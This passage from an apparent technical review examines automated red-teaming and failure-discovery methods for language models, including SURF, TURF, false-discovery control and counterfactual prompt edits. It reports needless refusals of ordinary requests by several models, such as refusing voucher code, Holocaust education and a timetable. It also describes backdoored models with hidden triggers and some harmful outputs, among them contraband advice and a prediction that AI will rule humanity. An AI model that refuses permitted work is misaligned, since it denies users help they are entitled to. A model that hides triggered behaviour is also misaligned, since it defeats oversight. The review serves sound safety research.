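Both methods beat random sampling in all 24 combinations of model and principle. Even at the smallest margin, 2.2 points, GPT-4.1-Mini would be expected to judge a typical response from the higher-scoring category to be the worse of the two about nine times in ten. Category-Level RL scored higher than Query-Category Iteration in 19 of the 24 combinations, though often only slightly. Query-Category Iteration needed far fewer prompts to find good categories, so it is the better choice when queries to the target model are expensive.

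However, the researchers turned the filter off for this comparison, so many of the highest-scoring categories probably describe prompts that ask for bad behaviour outright, as the two for abuse do. The evidence on innocent prompts consists of examples. In one, the prompts ask GPT-4.1-Mini for a list of prison survival tools with brief descriptions. Two of the three published responses recommend contraband such as improvised blades, lockpicks or home-made alcohol, while the third suggests mental resilience and trustworthy relationships. In another, the prompt asks Llama for a timeline of future technology, and the response predicts that AI will rule humanity. Rahn and colleagues report that this prediction is far more likely if the request is in Chinese and asks for a sequential list, though they give no rates.

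A high score also doesn't mean that a category will cause many failures in use. Suppose that one in 100,000 user prompts fits a category with a failure rate of 29 percent, while one in 100 fits another with a failure rate of 0.1 percent. In a million prompts, the first category would produce about three failures and the second about ten. The search would still rank the first far higher because the score doesn't depend on how common a category is.

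### SURF and its attribute weights

SURF, by Murray and colleagues, is a simpler search that requires no new training. The analyst writes a rubric for the failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a language model scores each response against it from 0 to 100. Scores above 70 are for clear failures. The rubric also includes criteria for realistic prompts and surprising responses, which partly replace the filter.

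The attributes come from a fixed list. The researchers extracted them from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published its data. In each round, SURF typically draws 360 sets of up to five attributes, and a language model writes a prompt to fit each set. The target model responds, the judge scores the responses, and the system keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds in a buffer. It then gives each attribute a the weight

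w(a) = sum of the scores s_j of the prompts in the buffer that have attribute a.

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability of drawing that attribute in the next round. In the first round, when the buffer is empty, every attribute is equally likely.

Suppose that a search for needless refusals has three prompts in its buffer:

| Prompt | Score | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | mentions money, asks for code |
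| 2 | 80 | mentions money, is in Dutch |
| 3 | 30 | asks for code, is polite |

"Mentions money" gets a weight of 90 + 80 = 170, "asks for code" gets 90 + 30 = 120, "is in Dutch" gets 80 and "is polite" gets 30. The total is 400, so the next round draws these attributes with probabilities of 42.5, 30, 20 and 7.5 percent, respectively. More of the new prompts will mention money, and if they also score well, they will push the third prompt out of the buffer, and the attribute "is polite" will disappear with it.

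The weights depend on how often an attribute has succeeded, but not on how often the search has tried it. If 100 prompts mentioned money and two reached the buffer, while two were in Dutch and one reached it, Dutch has the higher success rate but less than half the weight. The search then tries money more often, which gives it more chances to succeed. Ranking descriptions by the number of failures they fit, while ignoring the passes, has the same fault. Under the published formula, an attribute that is in no stored prompt has a weight of zero, so the search can't try it again. Different runs settle on different attributes, so the researchers typically run 15 searches in parallel, for about 20 rounds each.

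SURF returns prompts, each with the attributes used to create it, rather than a description. An analyst can use these attributes as candidate predicates, but SURF doesn't combine them into a category or test which ones are necessary.

### What the search found about needless refusals

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on seven models and took 75 of the highest-scoring prompts for each model and type of failure. The table shows how many of these prompts led to needless refusals and how many led the model to contradict a user who was right.

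| Model | Needless refusal | Wrongly contradicting the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% |

Some of the refusals are clearly mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 was asked to write a function for buying vouchers, modelled on one that lists invoices. It refused and called the request dangerous and probably illegal. GPT-5.1 refused an educational request about the Holocaust, and Grok refused to help with an ordinary timetable.

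The 100 percent figure is a share of the 75 best results from a long search, so it does not mean that Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1 refuses all or even most harmless requests. At the typical settings, a search tests up to 360 × 20 × 15 = 108,000 prompts. If a model needlessly refused one in every thousand of these, that would give 108 refusals, enough to fill all 75 places. So the four models at 100 percent could have very different refusal rates in ordinary use.

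The low figures are more informative. The same kind of search produced only one needless refusal among the 75 prompts for Opus 4.5 and ten for Gemini 3, so such refusals must be rarer in these models or harder for SURF to find. The Opus figure may be too low, though. Opus 4.5 is the judge in the published rubric, which is for wrongly contradicting the user, and if it also judged the refusals, it may have accepted its own reasons for refusing more readily than other models' reasons.

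### Do the failures survive rewording?

A prompt can get into the final 75 because of one unlucky response or an odd choice of words. To check for this, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times without changing its substance, and collected 100 responses to every version. The average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, but were low in a search for unnecessary mathematics. Rewording reduced failure rates only slightly.

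This is strong evidence that most of the failures don't depend on exact wording. The same test shows that even SURF's best prompts often get a good response on another try, which the table can't show because it counts each prompt once. Rewording leaves the attributes in place, so to find out which of them matter, an analyst would have to change one at a time, as in the test on Paris.

Sometimes a failure is easy to reproduce but hard to describe. Haiku 4.5 often says correct sums are wrong, and researchers asked it about 2 + 5 = 7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It wrongly answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear pattern in which wordings or formats led to the error. The same could happen with refusals, and a proposer that must produce a description would then invent one.

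Most of these tests sent a single prompt without a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a company adds before each conversation. Failure rates were much lower when the researchers repeated the search with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Developers should therefore test a description with the system prompt their users will have before deciding how serious the described failure is.

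### How many discoveries are false?

The more categories a search tries, the more luck is likely to inflate the best category's score. With 102,400 prompts, Query-Category Iteration can score about 400 categories on 16 prompts each. Even if every category had a true failure rate of 20 percent, the best one would have at least 8 failures in 16 prompts about 94 percent of the time.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of search reports false patterns. They tested five methods in which a language model sends prompts to a target model and reports patterns in its behaviour without testing them statistically. One task was to find dishes whose recipes are longer in French than in English, and another was to find requests that lead an image generator to draw cats of a certain colour. None of the tasks were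 about safety, and the five methods did not include Query-Category Iteration or SURF.

The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new prompts. They estimated that between 40 and 95 percent of the patterns were false, depending on the method. Some patterns that failed the retest may have been real but too weak to show up in 100 prompts, so they mainly used an estimate that allows for this.

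Their remedy is to use half of the prompts for the search and half to test the reported patterns, each of which gets a p-value. The system converts the p-value to an e-value, another measure of evidence, for which larger means stronger:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ set in advance between 0 and 1.

It then sorts the patterns from the largest e-value to the smallest and finds the largest k for which

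k × E(k) / K ≥ 1/α.

It accepts the first k patterns. Here K is the largest number of patterns that the search is allowed to report, and α is the false discovery rate that the analyst will tolerate. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50. If K is 20 and α is 0.1, four patterns with this p-value will just pass, because 4 × 50 / 20 = 10. A single pattern would need an e-value of 200, or a p-value of about 0.000006. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction would accept it at 0.005. (In the experiments, Madras and colleagues used a refined version that is somewhat less strict.)

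This strictness makes the guarantee hold however the patterns are related, which matters because categories that share attributes are closely related. An analyst can also multiply e-values from successive batches of new prompts, which makes it valid to look at the results, decide that a category needs more evidence, and test it again. Doing this with ordinary p-values, and stopping as soon as one is significant, would produce far too many false findings.

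The testing step lowered the false discovery rate to about the chosen 10 percent, but the methods found 36 percent fewer true patterns on average with the same number of prompts. DISCO, the researchers' own method, recovers some of this loss. It tests patterns in small batches, drops those with weak evidence, and sets K to the number of patterns it tested rather than a maximum fixed beforehand. It found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee.

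Searches for safety failures could use the same step, since it requires only a pass or fail label for each new prompt and a baseline rate for comparison. But new prompts from the same generator share its biases. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may not hold outside the setup that produced the prompts, and they did not test whether their own patterns hold elsewhere. For a category such as the one about Paris, an analyst could have a different language model write the final prompts, or look for real users' prompts that fit the category.

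## Does a description name the cause of the failures?

A description can pass every check on held-out prompts and still name a property that doesn't cause the failures. In an invented test of 2,000 harmful requests, the target model answers 400. The failing prompts are more likely than the passing ones to be in Chinese and to ask for a list. Only asking for a list has an effect, since the model answers half of the requests for a list and a tenth of the others in either language. The two properties usually occur together because the people who built the test took the Chinese prompts from a source full of requests for lists.

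| | Asks for a list | Does not ask for a list |
|---|---|---|
| In Chinese | 225 of 450 fail (50%) | 5 of 50 fail (10%) |
| In English | 25 of 50 fail (50%) | 145 of 1,450 fail (10%) |

"Asks for a list" has a validity of 0.47 and "is in Chinese" has a validity of 0.41, but the verifier's mistakes can reverse this order. Language is easy to recognise, so the figure for "is in Chinese" should barely change. If the verifier misses 10 percent of the prompts that ask for a list and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others, the figure for "asks for a list" will fall to 0.40. Held-out prompts won't help, because they come from the same sources and contain the same coincidence.

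Zhong and colleagues warn that D5 finds correlation rather than causation, and they illustrate the danger with one of their own discoveries. In a collection of happy moments, those written by women more often mentioned children or family. This difference could arise even if family doesn't matter more to women. Women may simply mention people of all kinds more often, or crowdworkers who associate women's activities with family may have seen family in texts that don't mention it.

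The table for the invented test answers the question, because it shows that prompts asking for a list fail at the same rate in English and Chinese. An analyst can make this comparison without collecting new responses, but only because the test happens to contain some English requests for lists and some Chinese requests without them. The comparison also covers only the properties that somebody thought to check. If most of the list requests came from one collection of attacks, some other feature of that collection could be the real cause.

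### Changing one attribute at a time

An analyst who can query the target model can take prompts that have both properties and change just one property. About half of the Chinese requests for lists still fail after the analyst translates them into English, but only about a tenth fail if the analyst leaves them in Chinese and asks for a paragraph instead.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, automate a version of this test that works on single words. Their method looks for small sets of words without which a prompt would no longer produce the unwanted behaviour:

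1. The model responds to the prompt many times, and a classifier labels each response. The share of bad responses is the prompt's score.
2. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the method replaces one word with underscores, collects the same number of new responses and computes the score again. It repeats this for every word.
3. Any word whose removal brings the score below the threshold counts as an explanation.
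4. The method then tries sets of two or more of the remaining words, smallest sets first, until it has five explanations or runs out of time.

In a study of toxic language, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller OLMo 2 1B each continue 1,000 prompts 100 times. Most of the prompts never led to toxic text, and only 0.6 percent of OLMo's responses were toxic. The researchers then looked for explanations of the worst prompts, using a threshold of 5 toxic responses in 100. One prompt said that the news site Breitbart, under Steve Bannon, had published a call to fly the Confederate flag with pride. Nine of Llama's 100 continuations were toxic. Masking either "Bannon" or "Under" reduced this number to 0, and masking "call" reduced it to 1.

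"Under" seems unlikely to make a model toxic, and chance may explain some of these results. OLMo scored 6 in 100 on the same prompt. If masking a word had no effect and the true rate stayed at 6 percent, the new score would fall below the threshold about 28 percent of the time. That would produce four or five false explanations from the prompt's 17 words. The five words the method listed for OLMo gave stronger evidence, because masking them lowered the score to 0 or 1. But the researchers had selected the prompts with the highest scores, so the true rate was probably below 6 percent, which would make such low scores more likely by chance.

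The researchers also tested whether the words led to toxic responses when used in new prompts. A language model wrote prompts around five words drawn at random from the explanations, and 3.0 percent of OLMo's responses were toxic. With five words drawn from anywhere in the most toxic prompts, the figure was 2.3 percent. So most of the increase over the usual 0.6 percent came from using any words from those prompts, rather than the specific words the method had identified.

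### An edit needs a control

Any edit to a prompt changes its wording as well as the attribute of interest, and models react to wording. In another experiment, Goethals and colleagues took story prompts that led to negative text and paraphrased the sentences that their method identified as responsible. The average negativity score fell from 0.39 to 0.28. When they paraphrased the same number of sentences at random, it fell to 0.31, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on which sentences were paraphrased.

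Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found the same problem in medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.9 percent of 919 questions differently when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1 percent differently when they only paraphrased one sentence. They propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. With this control, only 5 of 120 tests of how gender and writing style affect medical decisions remained statistically significant. The same approach did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so the control does not hide every effect.

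The analyst also has to collect new responses to the unedited prompts, because a prompt that failed once may pass when it is sent again. Suppose 100 Chinese requests for lists failed, and the analyst translates them into English. If each request fails on half of all tries in either language, about 50 of the translations will fail. The drop from 100 to 50 isn't evidence that the language matters, because sending the original Chinese prompts again would also have produced about 50 failures.

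Masking words is also a poor way to remove many attributes. A request can ask for a list without containing the word "list", and masking one word of a Chinese prompt leaves the rest in Chinese. The system by Arcuschin and colleagues edits the attribute itself. For each suspected influence on a hiring, loan or admission decision, a language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. The system then creates a version of each application with the suspected influence and a version without it. A judge discards any suspected influence whose edits also change something else.

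The analysis then counts the pairs in which the two versions had different outcomes. For a safety test, let n be the number of pairs, n₊ the number in which only the version with the attribute fails, and n₋ the number in which only the version without it fails. Then

effect = (n₊ − n₋) / n.

If 200 Chinese prompts from the invented test are each written in two versions, one that asks for a list and one that doesn't, only the list version will fail in about 90 pairs and only the other version in about 10. The effect of asking for a list is therefore 0.40. If 200 requests for lists are each written in Chinese and in English, only the Chinese version will fail in about 50 pairs and only the English version in about 50. The outcome changes in half of these pairs, but the effect of language is zero because the changes cancel out. An analyst who counted the changes but ignored their direction would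 wrongly conclude that language matters a great deal.

The result can also depend on how the analyst makes the edit. Arcuschin and colleagues varied an applicant's gender by changing pronouns, first names or explicit labels, among other edits. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women in hiring was nearly twice as large with one of these edits as with another. An analyst testing "asks for a list" should therefore replace the request for a list in several ways, such as by asking for a paragraph, a letter or a table.

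### Confirmers and decoys

Editing the test's prompts shows how a model responds to similar prompts. An analyst can also write new prompts, some that contain the suspected cause and some that resemble those but lack it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) calls the first kind confirmers and the second kind decoys. It studies models that behave normally unless a prompt contains a particular trigger. In its main example, a model answers with a quotation from Voldemort whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter.

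In one proposed search, a language model reads the prompts that look most and least suspicious based on the suspect model's internal activity. It then writes a description of the trigger, along with a batch of confirmers and decoys. For the Harry Potter model, a confirmer might be gushing praise for the books, and a decoy might be a calm question about who wrote them. The suspect model responds to both, and the language model uses the results to revise its description. The search ends when the language model is confident in its description or the budget runs out.

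Haselhorst and colleagues propose this search as future work and did not run it, so there is no figure for how often it finds the trigger. They tested only the measure of suspicion that would guide it. To compute it, they train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. In all 12 suspect models, prompts containing the trigger scored higher on average than near-misses, though the gap was small for one model tested for political censorship. The measure requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

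Decoys are useful even on their own. Suppose a language model tests "is in Chinese" by writing 50 Chinese prompts in the style of the failures. Most will ask for lists, and if all of them do, about 25 will fail, which seems to confirm the description. But if the decoys are the same 50 requests in English, about 25 will fail too, which rules out being in Chinese as the cause. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a paper on building models with known flaws for research, makes a similar point. A high rate of bad behaviour on prompts with the trigger is not enough to show that the trigger causes it, because the model may behave the same way without the trigger.

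A system that tests only cases meant to confirm a suspected cause can therefore mistake a general weakness for a specific one. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as editing files. After a failure, it names a suspected trigger and builds new tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data or file format. If it tests at least three new tasks and the same error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, it attributes the error to the agent rather than to the original task.

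This is a good test of whether an error is more than a one-off, but the system never removes the trigger. Suppose an agent makes an error in 30 percent of its runs, whatever the task. If it gets three attempts at each of three new tasks, and one error is enough for a task to count, the error will pass the test about 73 percent of the time. The trigger will look like the cause even though it has no effect. In a separate check, people accepted 90.0 percent of the system's descriptions as matching the failures assigned to them, but a description can match a failure without naming its cause.

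### Looking in the training data

The tests so far can show that requests for lists cause failures, but not why the model treats them differently. To find out why, researchers can look in the training data. Murray and colleagues, who built the search tool SURF, also built TURF, which traces a failure back to training examples. Its explanations have the form "when the model sees this trigger, it does this, which causes this violation."

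Before it can trace anything, TURF needs descriptions of the training data. A language model writes ten attributes for each training prompt and ten for each response, and a program sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups of similar ones. TURF then takes four steps for each failure:

1. One language model describes the failing response in ten attributes without knowing which rule it broke. A second model, which knows the rule, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
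2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each group of prompt attributes appears.
4. It checks which attribute of the failing prompt belongs to the group with the highest count, and reports that attribute as the trigger.

The first model isn't given the rule because models that are given it tend to write uninformative descriptions, such as "the response failed to follow instructions."

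The researchers applied TURF to Tülu 3 because its training data are public. Tülu 3 sometimes writes code that nobody asked for when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. Using TURF, the researchers found that 831 of the 1,000 closest matches came from prompts with elaborate wording. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 percent of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also wrote that its developer, Ai2, had made other companies' models. The researchers used TURF to trace this to a set of 220 prompts about the model's identity, out of about 940,000 prompts.

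In one of the failures, Tülu 3 refuses ordinary questions about the iPhone 13. A keyword search was enough to trace the refusals to the model's training data, which include several examples of refusing to give technical details of that phone. The model apparently learned to refuse the topic rather than to protect confidential information.

TURF's counts don't account for how common an attribute is in the rest of the training data. If 80 percent of all training prompts were polite, about 800 of any 1,000 matches would be polite too, whatever the failure. Dividing each count by the attribute's overall frequency would help. The result would still be a correlation in the training data, and only an experiment could show that the examples caused the failure.

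Murray and colleagues ran such experiments by retraining Tülu 3 on altered data. About 250 of the original training examples correct questions with a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had also learned to reject true premises, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers removed the corrections, or added examples that answered questions with true premises normally, the retrained models rejected fewer true premises but still rejected over 90 percent of false ones.

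A second experiment traced Tülu 3's tendency to end answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct" to its training data. The phrase appears in 93 percent of the training responses to such problems, and models retrained without the phrase never used it.

These experiments are strong evidence about where the behaviours came from, but they covered only the first stage of training after the base model. In the released versions of Tülu 3, later stages sometimes strengthened such behaviours and sometimes weakened them, with no clear pattern. None of the retraining experiments involved refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones.

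Xue and colleagues provide the closest equivalent for safety. After finding that models learn to refuse the harmless parts of harmful training prompts, they tested a remedy by replacing about 22,000 general examples of helpful answers with 248 built from those harmless parts. In a version of Llama 3, refusals fell from 95.8 to 1.0 percent on school mathematics problems and from 99.9 to 59.2 percent on a difficult set of harmless prompts. The share of harmful requests the model answered in one test also rose, from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. The two sets of helpful examples differ in size and style as well as content, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

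### Failures with several causes

Changing one attribute at a time can mislead when two attributes interact. The table shows invented failure rates for three kinds of model. All three fail equally often on Chinese requests for lists, so they look the same if an analyst tests only those.

| | Chinese and list | Chinese only | List only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list matters | 50% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
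| The model fails only with both | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Either one is enough | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |

In the second row, removing either attribute lowers the failure rate to 10 percent, so an analyst who tests only the language will report it as the cause and miss the list. The third row is more dangerous because removing either attribute alone changes nothing. An analyst who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although both do. Testing all four combinations of the attributes distinguishes the three cases.

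Such combinations occur in practice. When Goethals and colleagues looked for the causes of negative stories, the average explanation contained more than two sentences, so masking one sentence was often not enough. Haselhorst and colleagues built a model that gives left-leaning answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Their measure of suspicion flagged prompts about policy and prompts that claimed an official-sounding role as separate groups, so a reader would still have had to work out that both were required.

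Different failures can have different causes. In a 2024 study, predictors of successful attacks worked poorly on types of attack left out of their training data. An explanation for failures on role-play prompts may therefore not hold for requests in code.

### What the tests cost and when a correlate is enough

Comparing subgroups in a finished test takes almost no extra work, so it should come first. Editing attributes takes more. Testing 200 prompts in three versions (the original, one with the attribute removed, and a paraphrase as a control) requires 600 new responses, and the analyst has to check that the edits changed only what they should. That is enough data to detect a difference as large as the one in the invented test. Detecting small effects takes far more. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 loan applications to establish that one model approved applicants from minority religions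 3.7 percentage points more often.

Masking words requires many responses if the behaviour is rare. At 100 responses per version, testing each word of a 17-word prompt takes 1,700 responses, and testing every pair takes another 13,600. Testing with confirmers and decoys requires perhaps 100 new prompts. Most of the work is making sure that the decoys lack the attribute and otherwise match the confirmers.

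Tracing failures to training data takes the most work. For Tülu 3, TURF needed about 19 million attributes before it could explain any failure, and each experiment with altered data required retraining. Only the developer of a closed model can trace its failures this way.

An analyst doesn't always need to know the cause. In the invented test, Chinese prompts fail 46 percent of the time and English ones 11 percent. That is a good reason to write more Chinese prompts next, and if those prompts vary enough in format, their results will show that the failures depend on the list rather than the language. The correlation also helps in deciding which responses a person should review first, as long as new prompts come from the same mix of sources.

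The description becomes unreliable when the mix of prompts changes. If only 5 percent of the harmful Chinese requests from real users ask for a list, the failure rate among them will be about 12 percent instead of 46 percent. A filter that blocks Chinese prompts would turn away many harmless users and miss every English request for a list. Training the model on more refusals in Chinese could be worse, because the model might learn to refuse harmless Chinese requests while continuing to answer harmful requests for lists in English.
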